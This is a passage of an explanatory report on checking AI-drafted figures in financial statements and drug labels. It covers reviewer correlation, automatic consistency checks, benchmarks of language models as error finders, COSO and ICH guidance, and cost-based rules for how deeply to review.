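Here r is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. If d is 0.6 and r is 0.5, 28 percent of the errors get past both reviewers. In the earlier example, 10 wrong figures reached the reviewers. One reviewer would miss 4 of them. Two reviewers would both miss 1.6 if r is 0, 2.8 if r is 0.5, and 4 if r is 1.

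Two reviewers can miss the same errors even if they never speak to each other, because some errors are hard for everyone. If half of the errors are easy and each reviewer catches 90 percent of them, while the other half are hard and each catches 30 percent, then each reviewer catches 60 percent overall. Together they miss 1 percent of the easy errors and 49 percent of the hard ones, or 25 percent of all errors. They would miss only 16 percent if every error were equally hard to catch.

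Experiments with teams of three show the same shortfall. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) gives results for students who inspected a spreadsheet alone and then met to pool their findings, and for a software experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono. Bishop and McDaid calculated what every possible trio of their students would have found together, rather than forming actual teams. The last column shows what three people would catch if their misses were independent.

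| Task | One person | Three people | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, students who met in teams | 63 percent | 83 percent | 95 percent |
| Spreadsheet, calculated trios of students | 58 percent | 81 percent | 93 percent |
| Software code | 23 percent | 44 percent | 54 percent |

The trios were calculated, so their members could not have influenced each other or left the work to a colleague. The gap between 81 and 93 percent must therefore come from errors that most students found hard. Adding more reviewers of the same kind is an inefficient way to catch those errors, and a reviewer who uses a different method may help more.

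### Whether double-checking works in practice

Hospitals have tested second checkers much more than finance departments have. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes independent checks from "primed" ones, in which the second nurse confirms details that the first has already supplied. A record that two people checked a dose doesn't show which kind of check it was. Two signatures on a drug's master production record don't show this either, although US rules require the second person to check independently.

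Independent checks are rare. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these, and the nurses performed one for 36. For another 3,296 doses the check was primed, meaning the first nurse shared information that could influence the second. The nurses made about as many errors with a double check as without one, 72 against 71 per 100 doses, counting every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. When a double check was optional, nurses who chose to do one made fewer errors, 29 per 100 doses instead of 37, perhaps because they called a colleague when they had a real doubt.

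*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that two checkers are better than one. Only one of its three good-quality studies showed a significant link between double checks and fewer errors. The review also reports that staff on three wards for elderly patients recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did, but these counts relied partly on voluntary incident reports and so probably missed many errors.

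A simulation with 43 pairs of nurses is closer to the problem of a wrong strength on a label. When hospital policy called for a double check, 33 percent of the pairs noticed a wrong dose, compared with 9 percent when it called for a single check. The two groups were handling different drugs, and the difference in detection rates could be due to chance.

The strongest test of independent checking, published in March 2026, was a randomised simulation in which 82 nurses from two children's hospitals checked medicines both alone and in independent pairs. Single nurses caught 66.3 percent of the planted errors and pairs caught 77.7 percent. If the nurses' misses had been statistically independent, pairs would have caught about 89 percent. The result implies a correlation of roughly 0.5 between the two nurses' misses, where 0 means the misses are independent and 1 means the second nurse catches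 nothing the first missed.

Working in pairs helped only the more experienced nurses. Those with at least five years in the job caught 82.5 percent of the errors in pairs and 63.2 percent alone. Less experienced nurses caught slightly fewer in pairs, 67.0 percent compared with 73.0 percent alone. One reason may be social loafing, the tendency to put less effort into a shared task. The less experienced nurses did considerably better when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Pairs also took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines.

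*Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an opinion article in Hospital + Healthcare, argues from results like these that hospitals should stop requiring double checks. It cites an evaluation of ending mandatory double-checking for high-risk medicines, which followed 4,417 children over 40 months and found no increase in errors or deaths. This is a serious argument against routine second signatures, but it is less persuasive against a second check of a published figure, because a nurse checks one dose for one patient, while a wrong strength in the prescribing information can affect everyone who takes the drug.

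An independent check of a drafted figure means working from the source document and recording a result before seeing the first reviewer's. A second reviewer who only looks over the first one's tick marks is doing a primed check, and the Sydney results give little reason to expect that to help much. Review procedures can enforce this separation between reviewers.

### Measuring a team's own detection rate

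A company that hasn't tested its reviewers might assume that each will catch 40 to 60 percent of the wrong figures that get past the automatic checks, provided they have the source documents and enough time. That range is a guess, set a little below the laboratory results because AI drafts contain fewer and less obvious errors. If each reviewer catches 50 percent and the correlation between their results is 0.5, two reviewers would together catch about 62 percent.

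Planting errors in a draft gives a better estimate. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a design that a finance or labelling team could adapt. The experimenters inserted 36 errors into a research paper written by AI agents, then gave machine-learning researchers the paper, its code and an hour to find what was wrong. Everyone received the same flawed paper, so differences in the results could not come from easier or harder errors.

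The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones. Aurigemma and Panko warn that people tend to plant simple errors, which are easier to define, and then overestimate how well reviewers find difficult ones. A team could choose errors from a log of the mistakes its tool made in testing, including figures copied correctly but from the wrong period.

A precise estimate also requires many planted errors. If a team catches 12 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 percent. If it catches 120 of 200 over several reviews, the range narrows to about 53 to 67 percent.

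## Run automatic checks before people review

Ordinary software can test every total, link and unit in a draft within seconds, so it should run before anyone starts reading. In *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), a checker with 15 accounting rules caught 52.8 percent of the errors planted in company accounts and raised no false alarms, while most language models flagged nearly every correct set of accounts as wrong. A wrong source figure that appears consistently throughout a draft passes all such checks, and the errors that software misses are probably harder for people to notice too.

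### Checks for accounts

Accounts contain many numbers that must agree with each other. The table lists the main checks, each with an error it would miss.

| Check | What the software compares | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Totals | Lines with their subtotal, and assets with liabilities plus equity | Two amounts swapped within one subtotal |
| Links between statements | Net income in the income statement and the cash flow statement, or closing cash in the cash flow statement and the balance sheet | A net income that is wrong in both places |
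| Prior-year balances | Last year's figures in the draft with last year's filing | A wrong figure for this year |
| XBRL rules | The sign, unit, period and sums of the tagged figures with what the rules allow | A wrong value with a valid tag |
| Ledger links | Each figure with the ledger balance it came from | A link to the wrong account or quarter |

Some mismatches are legitimate. Closing cash in the cash flow statement often includes restricted cash, which the balance sheet may show on another line, and a restatement can change last year's figures. Someone has to write these exceptions into the rules, or the checks will raise the same false alarms every quarter.

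The SEC's filing system tests the XBRL tags when a company files, and XBRL US, an industry consortium, publishes more rules that companies can run before filing. The tags cover the financial statements and notes but generally not the management discussion or the earnings release, so Lyft's forecast of 500 basis points had no tag to check.

Ledger links are probably the most useful of these checks, because they compare this year's figures with something outside the draft. The model inserts a reference to an account, a subsidiary and a period instead of typing an amount. Code then fetches the balance, applies the scale and prints the number. This removes most copying errors, but a model can still choose the wrong reference, and the newest models' typical mistake is to attach correct digits to the wrong period or company. So the software should show the reviewer the account, subsidiary and period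 next to each figure.

### Checks for drug labels

For an existing medicine, the software should compare the draft label with the last approved text. If an AI tool has rewritten whole paragraphs, a word-by-word comparison produces too many differences to be useful, so the software should extract every number with its unit and list the ones that changed. A maximum daily dose that went from 4 mg to 40 mg would stand out in that list. The team also needs a list of intended changes, because a comparison with the old text won't flag a dose that should have changed and didn't. A new drug has no earlier label, so its figures need checking against the trial reports and the approved specification.

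Checks on units and limits start by converting every amount to the same unit. Comparing the result with a list of permitted strengths then works better than using a range. If a tablet comes in 0.25, 0.5 and 1 mg, a range of 0.1 to 5 mg would accept 2.5 mg, which a list would reject. A list would still have missed the error on Endo's clonazepam cartons, because the printed 0.125 mg is a real strength of that drug.

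Code can also compare sections with each other. The strength and dose in Highlights should match the full text, and the single dose times the number of doses per day should not exceed the daily maximum. If the draft recommends 2 mg three times a day and gives a daily maximum of 4 mg, at least one of the three numbers is wrong.

Companies send drug labels to FDA in a format called Structured Product Labeling, which has separate fields for details such as strength and product code. Validation can find an empty field or a malformed code. It can't detect that a 0.25 mg tablet has 2.5 mg in its strength field, because both are valid entries, but a script can compare that field with the printed text.

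### Why ordinary code should do the arithmetic

A language model that adds up a column without a calculator predicts the digits of the answer. Leading models working this way got about a quarter of spreadsheet totals, averages and maximums wrong. A formula gives the same answer every time, and a reviewer can read it, test it on known cases and reuse it next quarter.

Code can do the arithmetic correctly and still return the wrong figure if it is given the wrong inputs. Lyft's profit margin for 2023 was 1.6 percent because the company divides adjusted earnings by gross bookings. Dividing by its revenue of $4.4 billion instead would have given about 5 percent. Someone therefore has to approve the formula once and check its inputs every time.

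Checks also need to allow for rounding. Three costs of $1.4 million each print as 1, 1 and 1 in a table in millions, but their total of $4.2 million prints as 4. Code that works from the unrounded ledger values avoids the problem. If it has only the printed figures, the tolerance should be a few units of the last digit, not a percentage. When Panda loosened the rule checker's tolerance from 0.01 to 1 percent, the share of errors it caught fell from 52.8 to 38.6 percent. With a 5 percent tolerance, it caught only 21.5 percent of errors, and it would also pass the 4 percent overstatement of profit in the SEC's example.

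### FinVerBench: errors planted in real accounts

FinVerBench is a May 2026 preprint by a single author, Panda, so other researchers may not have checked its results. Panda took the annual statements of 43 large US companies from their XBRL data and changed one figure at a time, by 0.5 to 25 percent. This produced 1,942 faulty sets of statements alongside the 43 correct ones.

| Type of error | Faulty sets | Caught by 15 rules (percent) |
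|---|---|---|
| Broken link between statements | 738 | 100.0 |
| Wrong sum within a statement | 516 | 31.0 |
| Mismatch between years | 516 | 14.2 |
| One figure changed by a set percentage | 172 | 32.0 |
| All | 1,942 | 52.8 |

At the tightest tolerance, the checker caught errors of half a percent about as readily as errors of 20 percent, but only in figures that a rule covered.

The checker raised no false alarms with 15 rules because Panda had kept only rules that the correct statements satisfied exactly. With 30 rules, it caught every error but also flagged all 43 correct sets of statements. Some of the extra rules needed lines that were missing from the simplified statements, which averaged 37 current-year figures per company. One rule required capital expenditure to equal all cash from investing, which ignores acquisitions and sales of investments. On correct statements, it could be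 off by more than 1,000 percent.

A company checking its own accounts has every line, so it could run far more than 15 rules without this problem and might catch more than 52.8 percent of errors. The rate could also be lower, because each planted error changed one figure and left the related ones alone, while real errors often carry through to the totals, where these rules can't detect them. The 52.8 percent is close to the 50 percent assumed earlier for automatic checks only by coincidence, so a company still has to measure its own rate.

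Panda then gave language models a smaller set of 43 correct and 62 faulty statements, with a checklist of relationships to test. Fourteen runs were complete. Panda left out a fifteenth, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, because 40 of its 108 requests failed.

| Checker | Faulty statements caught (percent) | Correct statements flagged (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 rules | 51.6 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100 | 0 |
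| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0 | 20.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1 | 51.2 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 93.5 | 74.4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1 | 83.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 95.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 95.3 |
| Seven others, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 100 |

Nine of the fourteen runs flagged 95 to 100 percent of the correct statements as errors. The seven lowest-scoring runs answered "error" every time, so a program that always printed "error" would get the same score.

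Panda examined GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that in 39 of them the model had identified a real gap but misread its cause, which a calculator would not have fixed. For Cisco, it added cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The rest was in assets that the simplified statement didn't list. The prompt was partly at fault, because its checklist included exactly that test. Panda also wrote a version that warns about missing lines but did not test it across the models. The false alarm rates therefore reveal more about the effect of a poor checklist than about the best these models can do.

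Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also had help. Changing $532 million by 0.5 percent gives $534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in a statement that otherwise uses whole millions. When Panda rounded the planted errors as a real report would, the model caught 79.0 percent of them, or 49 of 62, still with no false alarms. (Panda used Claude for coding and analysis, and declares no affiliation with its maker, Anthropic.)

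A model that raised no false alarms in 43 cases could still have a false positive rate of about 8 percent. Suppose a company checks 100 draft statements, 10 of which contain an error. At that rate, and with a detection rate of 79 percent, the model would flag about 8 of the incorrect statements and 7 of the correct ones. The absence of false alarms also may not carry over to a newer version, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every correct statement.

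### FinED-Bench: language models as reviewers of prose

Rules work on tables but are hard to apply to prose such as a contract or a management discussion. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) introduced FinED-Bench, which tests whether language models can find errors in such text. It contains 973 mostly Chinese financial documents, such as research reports, contracts and prospectuses, with 4,123 planted errors. The model had to quote the faulty sentence and name the type of error.

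GPT-4o had the best overall score. It caught 67 percent of the errors, but only 38 percent of what it flagged was actually wrong. The table compares it with Qwen3-14B, a small open model, on errors that involve numbers.

| Type of error | GPT-4o: caught (percent) | GPT-4o: flags that were right (percent) | Qwen3-14B: caught (percent) | Qwen3-14B: flags that were right (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
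| Wrong unit | 90.0 | 73.9 | 61.6 | 78.7 |
| Missing number | 74.4 | 54.9 | 40.7 | 73.8 |
| Different values for the same item | 60.0 | 9.5 | 23.2 | 17.6 |
| Miscalculation | 22.2 | 6.3 | 12.6 | 42.9 |

When GPT-4o reported a miscalculation, it was wrong about 15 times out of 16. Both models did worst on the last two types, which code can often check exactly once it has extracted the numbers. They were much better at noticing wrong units and missing numbers, errors that are hard to write rules for in free text.

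GPT-4o's score may be too high because it also wrote the planted errors and helped screen them. But the marking was strict. A model that found the right sentence but named the wrong type of error got no credit, even though the flag would still have helped a human reviewer.

Most of the models are also old, and the GPT tests on the main set date from May 2025. On a small English set of 56 documents, the newer GPT-5 caught 50 percent of the errors, and 57 percent of its flags were right. Two second-year finance students who reviewed 100 of the main documents caught 44 to 61 percent of the errors, depending on the category, and about 84 percent of their flags were right. Their advantage over GPT-4o was far fewer false alarms.

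The wording of the request also affects how well a model finds errors. In tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-14B caught 40 percent of errors when asked to look for all types together and 50 percent when asked to look for one type at a time, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 46 to 21 percent. Results were also much worse on long documents. On a scale that combines both measures, the best score was under 10 percent for bond prospectuses, compared with almost 60 percent for short research reports.

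### Whether two models make the same mistakes

Having a second model from another supplier check the first may not solve these problems, because both models can make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model acting as judge also tended to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself.

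Adding more models doesn't necessarily improve accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the vote didn't always produce the right answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a small exploratory study, found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence.

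Choosing a very different model reduces the overlap in failures but doesn't eliminate it. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models on ten tests and used patterns in the models' writing to measure how different they were. The least similar pairs still failed together more often than chance predicts, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs.

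Most of this evidence comes from quizzes with a few fixed answers, where two models can easily choose the same wrong answer. Copying numbers from documents is closer to the work of a finance or labelling team. In *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews using GPT‐5.2 and Google Gemini Pro*, Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro extract the same 384 items from eight surgical studies. GPT-5.2 got 25 items wrong and Gemini 3 Pro got 21 wrong, including 15 that both got wrong. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only one or two. The correlation between their errors is about 0.6, slightly higher than the roughly 0.5 implied by the trial of nurses checking medicines in pairs.

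The paper's headline claim is that at least one model was fully correct on 95.1 percent of the items, but its table supports only 88.3 percent (339 of 384). The resident who marked the answers knew they came from AI, and some of the errors the models shared could come from mistakes in the human answer key.

Some evidence points the other way. In *Benchmarking the performance of large language models on medical genetics questions*, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 had similar accuracy but tended to fail on different questions. However, they made nine and eight errors out of 233, which is too few to be conclusive. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review, cites an extraction test in which a single older model was about 80 percent accurate, but answers on which two models agreed were 94 percent accurate. Agreement is therefore useful evidence that an answer is right,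 but 6 percent of the agreed answers in that test were still wrong.

A second model is most useful if it never sees the draft. It can extract each figure from the source document, and ordinary code can then compare its figures with those in the draft and send every mismatch to a person. In the surgical test, this would have flagged at least 10 of GPT-5.2's 25 errors. The other 15 could have gone undetected if both models gave the same wrong answer.

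### What consistency checks can't see

Consistency checks compare figures with each other, so they miss any error that changes all the figures consistently. In the earlier example, an AI tool used last quarter's freight bill of $5.0 million in a journal entry instead of this quarter's $7.5 million. If the company hasn't paid the bill yet, its freight liability is $2.5 million too low and its tax liability is $0.5 million too high. Total liabilities are then $2.0 million too low and equity is $2.0 million too high, so the balance sheet still balances. In the cash flow statement, the change in liabilities offsets the extra $2.0 million of net income, so closing cash is correct.

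Every total adds up and every link holds, including the link to the ledger. He et al. left balance sheets and income statements out of FinED-Bench partly because errors in them often start in the underlying data.

A rule that flags any variable cost unchanged from the previous quarter could have caught this error, because the draft repeated last quarter's freight bill exactly. A similar rule for unusually large changes in margin would have flagged Lyft's error. Such rules only mark a figure as suspicious, so they raise more false alarms than a check on totals, and somebody still has to look at the invoice.

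### Why detection rates can't simply be multiplied

Automatic checks remove mostly easy errors, so the human detection rate (d) in the formula for residual errors has to be estimated from the errors those checks miss.

The invented example below, with 20 wrong figures, shows what happens if a company measures d on unchecked drafts instead.

| Type of error | Wrong figures | Left after software | Caught by people (percent) | Left after people |
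|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks a total or link | 10 | 1 | 80 | 0.2 |
| Wrong unit or scale | 4 | 1 | 60 | 0.4 |
| Wrong period or source, used consistently | 6 | 6 | 30 | 4.2 |
| All | 20 | 8 | 40 of those left | 4.8 |

On the unchecked draft, the same people would have caught 61 percent of the 20 errors. The software catches 60 percent, so multiplying the two miss rates predicts 20 × 0.4 × 0.39 = 3.1 remaining errors. The actual number is 4.8, about 50 percent more, because most of the errors that reach the reviewers are of the hardest type to catch.

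Two studies offer some support for this pattern. The students in Aurigemma and Panko's experiment were better at catching mistakes in entering a sound plan than mistakes in the plan itself. The finance students in FinED-Bench caught 61 percent of the errors that needed only general knowledge and 44 percent of those that needed financial reasoning. Neither study tested people on errors that had already passed an automatic check, so it is unknown how much the share of errors they catch would drop in a real review.

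Reviewers may also look less carefully at a page that has passed every check, as radiologists did when they trusted an AI's suggestion. But they could catch more errors if they no longer have to add up columns and spend that time checking periods and sources. A company can find out which happens by planting errors in a draft, running its software, and counting how many of the remaining errors its reviewers catch. The company can then use the formula unchanged, with d measured by this test.

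## Choose how deep the review of each figure goes

Tracing every published figure to its source is usually worth the time, because a check takes a few minutes and a wrong figure can cost thousands of dollars. A reviewer also has to work out calculated and estimated figures again. Checking only the figures that an AI system marks as doubtful saves a lot of work but can miss errors, because in recent tests on invoices and receipts, a model's confidence was often a poor guide to its errors.

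### Five depths of review

The table lists the options from the most work to the least.

| Depth | What the reviewer does | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-performance of every figure | Produces each figure from the source without relying on the draft | Bad arithmetic, wrong inputs, miscopied digits | An error in the source itself |
| Tie-out of every figure | Traces each figure in the draft to its source | Miscopied digits, wrong units and signs, inventions | Omissions, and errors in figures that no source contains |
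| Review of a sample | Does either of these for some of the figures | An error that affects a whole table | Most one-off errors |
| Review of flagged exceptions | Checks only the figures that software marks as doubtful | Errors with a flag | Errors without one |
| Reading for plausibility | Reads the draft and asks whether each figure makes sense | Figures far from what the reader expects | Wrong figures of a believable size |

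Re-performance matters most for calculated figures. In FAITH's property fund example, a reviewer doing a tie-out could have confirmed the fund's share and the purchase price but still approved an answer that left out the venture's debt. A reviewer who recalculated the figure from the tables might have noticed the debt.

A light check can catch an error that a deep one misses. In the earlier freight example, a tie-out to the ledger would have confirmed the wrong bill, but someone reading for plausibility might have questioned the unchanged cost.

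The same is true of omissions. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) describes an accounting team that used AI to record expenses before the bills arrived, based on past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model stopped recording the monthly expense. A tie-out of the draft would not have found the missing expense. The team noticed it only by comparing the month's costs with what they expected, and the error still contributed to an adjustment the following month.

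A sensible review therefore combines a tie-out or re-performance with a separate reading for plausibility. The reading takes little effort but can't replace the other checks. A careful reader could have spotted Lyft's extra zero, but not a forecast of 55 basis points instead of 50.

### COSO's guidance on generative AI

COSO released the guidance on 23 February 2026. It advises companies to treat each output of a generative model as a claim that needs evidence, because the output is probabilistic and can be "confidently wrong". Human corroboration should be proportionate to the risk.

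COSO lists three factors for choosing a control: the effect of a possible error, how quickly the harm could spread, and how hard the error is to detect. The error in Lyft's forecast rated high on the first two because it moved the share price within hours, but low on the third because simple arithmetic could have exposed it. A first-quarter debt presented as the year-end figure is much harder to detect. A wrong figure in an internal draft may be just as hard to detect, but it can do little damage until someone publishes it.

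The guidance has no scale for these factors and no formula for combining them. It describes human review as ranging from full re-performance to sampling of exceptions, and lets the company choose. It also lists methods that a company can combine with human review, such as testing the model on known cases and comparing the outputs of several models, although those models may make the same mistakes.

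None of this changes COSO's main internal control framework, which dates from 2013. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) describes COSO's generative AI paper as guidance on applying that framework, not a formally issued framework or an update. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* likewise advises companies not to treat it as a prescriptive rulebook. A company that chooses a different method hasn't broken a rule, but its auditors will probably know the guidance and may ask why.

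### When a company relies on AI output

How much evidence a company needs also depends on whether it relies on the AI. Under COSO's working definition, a company relies on an AI system when management depends on the system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or works.

COSO uses journal entries, the individual records that make up the accounts, to show the difference between reliance on AI and non-reliance. Management relies on AI if the AI matches each entry to its supporting document and management approves the posting using only the AI's output. An example of non-reliance is when AI only suggests the matches, and the person responsible for the control redoes the matching for all or a sample of the entries and documents the review.

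A company that relies on the AI must meet the same standard of evidence as for any other control over financial reporting. COSO's list includes:

- a record of the prompt, the configuration and the model version
- a clear reason for the choice of sample, and a record of how the company resolved each exception
- enough retained evidence to support both the design of the control and its operation

For non-reliance, the evidence "may be proportionately lower".

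The distinction is useful for AI-drafted reports, where reliance on the tool can go unnoticed because the reviewer's signature looks the same either way. Many drafting tools can print a ledger reference beside each figure. A reviewer who approves the page after seeing that every figure has a reference is relying on the tool completely, while one who opens the ledger and compares the amounts is not.

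However, COSO is lenient about samples. Suppose AI matches 10,000 entries and the reviewer redoes 50 of them. COSO would call this non-reliance, even though the company has only the AI's output for the other 9,950 entries and whatever the sample implies about its quality. The reasons for choosing 50 therefore matter as much as they would under reliance.

### Scoring risks in the drug industry

Drug makers have graded risks formally for much longer. Their main guide is the European Medicines Agency's *ICH guideline Q9 (R1) on quality risk management* (2023). ICH is the international council where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical guidelines. The guideline's first principle is that any evaluation of risk should ultimately link to protecting the patient. Its second is that effort should match the level of risk, an idea also found in FDA's draft credibility framework for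 AI.

One of the guideline's tools is failure mode, effects and criticality analysis. A team lists the ways a process could fail and rates each one for severity, probability and detectability, which gives a relative score for ranking the failures. Severity and detectability correspond to COSO's effect of an error and difficulty of detection. COSO's third factor is speed, although elsewhere it tells companies to consider likelihood too.

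The guideline doesn't prescribe how to combine the ratings. A common method is to give each rating on a scale from 1 to 10, with 10 for detection meaning hardest to detect, and multiply them into a "risk priority number". Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, argue that multiplying them is mathematically invalid because the ratings only put failures in order, so an 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4.

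Two errors in a draft label show how the product of the ratings can mislead. The ratings are invented, but the arithmetic follows an example by Shebl and colleagues.

| Error | Severity | Probability | Detectability | Product | Product if severity rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side-effect rate off by a rounding slip | 3 | 8 | 8 | 192 | 256 |
| Tenfold dose | 8 | 3 | 8 | 192 | 216 |

Both errors score 192, so a team with time to deal with only one would have no reason to choose the tenfold dose. If the team then raised each error's severity by one point, the rounding slip would rank above the tenfold dose.

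The steps between ratings can also be very uneven. In the hospital study by Shebl and colleagues, a probability rating of 8 meant a failure about once a month, and a 9 meant one every three to four days. Moving a failure from 8 to 9 therefore meant it happened eight or nine times as often, but raised its score by only an eighth.

The study also found that some kinds of failure were never scored because nobody had listed them, which is a more basic problem. Two hospital teams had rated the possible failures in the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared their lists with 22 incidents that staff had reported. Nine of the incidents were of a kind that neither team had listed, and seven of those were omitted doses. The number of incidents is small, but people who list the ways a drafted figure can go wrong could easily forget that the draft might leave a figure out.

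The European Medicines Agency warns that badly designed scales and differences in how people perceive risk can distort the ratings. It also says companies should not use risk management to justify a practice that regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable, or cite a lack of resources as a reason for a less formal process. Both limits would suit finance teams too.

Ratings can still help a team list its risks and argue about them. But if an error in a figure could seriously hurt a patient, the team should give that figure the deepest check, whatever the product of its ratings. For the remaining figures, money is a better common unit. Shebl and colleagues cite, among other objections, that the scores generally can't be compared unless someone includes the costs.

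### A cost rule for everything else

The guideline allows companies to use benefit-cost analysis when they decide how far to reduce a risk. For a drafted figure, this leads to a simple rule:

**Check a figure if p · d · L > c**

As before, p is the error rate and d is the check's detection rate. L is the average loss if a wrong figure escapes, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 0.5 percent of figures are wrong, the check catches 60 percent of the errors, an escaped error costs $10,000 and a check costs $5. The check then saves an average of 0.005 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $30 per figure, or $25 after its own cost.

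These values are assumptions, so it helps to know how far off they can be before the answer changes. The $5 check is worth its cost as long as L, the loss from an escaped error, is more than about $1,670. If L is $10,000 as assumed, the check is worth its cost as long as more than about 1 figure in 1,200 is wrong. A more expensive check needs a larger L to justify it. *Pinocchio* (2026), a paper on estimating the uncertainty of language models, assumes in one illustration that a junior reviewer costs $20 per query and a senior one $50. At $20 per figure, L would have to exceed about $6,670.

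If automatic checks run first, p should be the share of figures that are still wrong after those checks. In this example, software that removed half of the errors would cut the saving from $30 to $15.

The rule compares one check with no check, so to choose a depth of review, a company should compare the net savings of each option. The table uses the same error rate of 0.5 percent, with invented detection rates and costs.

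| Check | Errors caught | Cost per figure | Net saving if L is $1,000 | Net saving if L is $5,000 | Net saving if L is $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading for plausibility | 10 percent | $0.20 | $0.30 | $2.30 | $4.80 |
| Tie-out | 60 percent | $5 | −$2 | $10 | $25 |
| Re-performance | 80 percent | $12 | −$8 | $8 | $28 |

Each check is the best choice in one column. At $5,000, tie-out is better than re-performance, even though re-performance passes the basic rule by preventing $20 of expected loss at a cost of $12. Re-performance prevents only $5 more expected loss than tie-out and costs $7 more.

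In a financial report, L depends on the figure's place and use. A wrong number of offices might lead only to an embarrassing email, but a wrong net income can be material, and the company may then have to restate its accounts and face investigators. L also has to be an average over the errors that could plausibly occur in that figure, from harmless rounding slips to a wrong scale.

The rule fails when an error could kill a patient. Suppose a company values a death at $10 million and puts the chance of a fatal error in a particular dose at one in 10 million. A check that catches 60 percent of such errors then saves 60 cents on average, so under the rule, the check isn't worth $5. The company should reject that conclusion because it couldn't have measured a probability that small, and it would be saving its own $5 by putting the risk on someone else. One wrong dose in the prescribing information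 could also kill many people. US rules require a second person to check a master production record regardless of the expected saving.

The error rate, p, is also often unknown. A company that tests its tool on 400 figures and finds no errors can't rule out an error rate of about 0.7 percent. That is nearly nine times the rate at which the $5 check becomes worth its cost when L is $10,000, so such a test isn't enough to justify skipping the check. The error rates for copied figures in FAITH were also far above the break-even point. Whoever wants to check less should have to show that the error rate is low enough.

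The rule also treats every figure separately, although one wrong heading can make a whole table wrong. Reviewers should therefore check headings, units and periods first, because this can prevent far more errors per minute than checking any single cell.

### Reviewing only the flagged figures

Exception-only review may provide most of the benefit of full review with much less work. In COSO's example, an AI agent reconciles accounts by matching records. It posts a match automatically only if its confidence in the match exceeds a validated threshold and the match triggers no policy exception. A person reviews everything else. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and someone must then sample the results to confirm they are still accurate.

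Whether this works depends on how many of the wrong figures fall below the threshold. If the system flags a share f of the wrong figures and reviewers catch a share d of those, the review catches f · d of all errors. Suppose a draft has 1,000 figures, 10 of them wrong. The system flags 200 figures, and reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors among those.

| How confidence relates to errors | Wrong figures among the 200 flagged | Caught | Left |
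|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 2 | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| Closely | 9 | 5.4 | 4.6 |

Checking all 1,000 figures would leave 4 errors, so checking only the 200 flagged using good confidence scores would give nearly the same result for a fifth of the work. The low-prevalence effect might also be weaker, since 9 in 200 of the flagged figures would be wrong, compared with 10 in 1,000 overall. If the scores were useless, almost all of the errors would remain, even though the company would have an orderly queue and a record of every exception.

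Recent evidence on models' own confidence is mostly discouraging. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two models at the Singapore bank OCBC on real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. The models' stated confidence was higher for a correct value than for a wrong one 55 to 74 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent. Asking the same question five times and counting the matching answers was no better overall, because a model that systematically misreads a document gives the same wrong answer every time. This is a serious weakness if a drafting tool consistently reads the wrong period or column.

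Jin and colleagues then looked for a threshold that would keep errors among the automatically approved values to 10 percent or less. Using the models' own signals, they could approve only 0.1 to 7.0 percent of values. Within the same limit, they could approve 49 to 72 percent using a separate scoring system, which checks whether the text is legible, whether the value is where that item usually appears, whether it passes rules such as net plus tax equals gross, and whether a second model's output matches.

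Similarly, Kumar (2026) found in *Beyond Logprobs* that neither the probabilities a model assigns to its words, nor its stated confidence, nor repeated questioning reliably separated right values from wrong ones. A score based on two different readings of the same document did better, and 99.1 percent of the values in its highest band were correct. Flags are therefore more useful when they draw on evidence other than the model's confidence in its own answer.

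Even these improved scores aren't good enough for published figures. A limit of 10 percent would allow 100 errors among 1,000 automatically approved figures, and a drafting tool with an error rate of 1 percent would meet that limit without a confidence score. Kumar's best band still had 0.9 percent of its values wrong, or 9 in 1,000. A threshold is useful only if it brings the error rate well below the tool's average, and these results don't show that it can for a tool that is already right 99 percent of the time.

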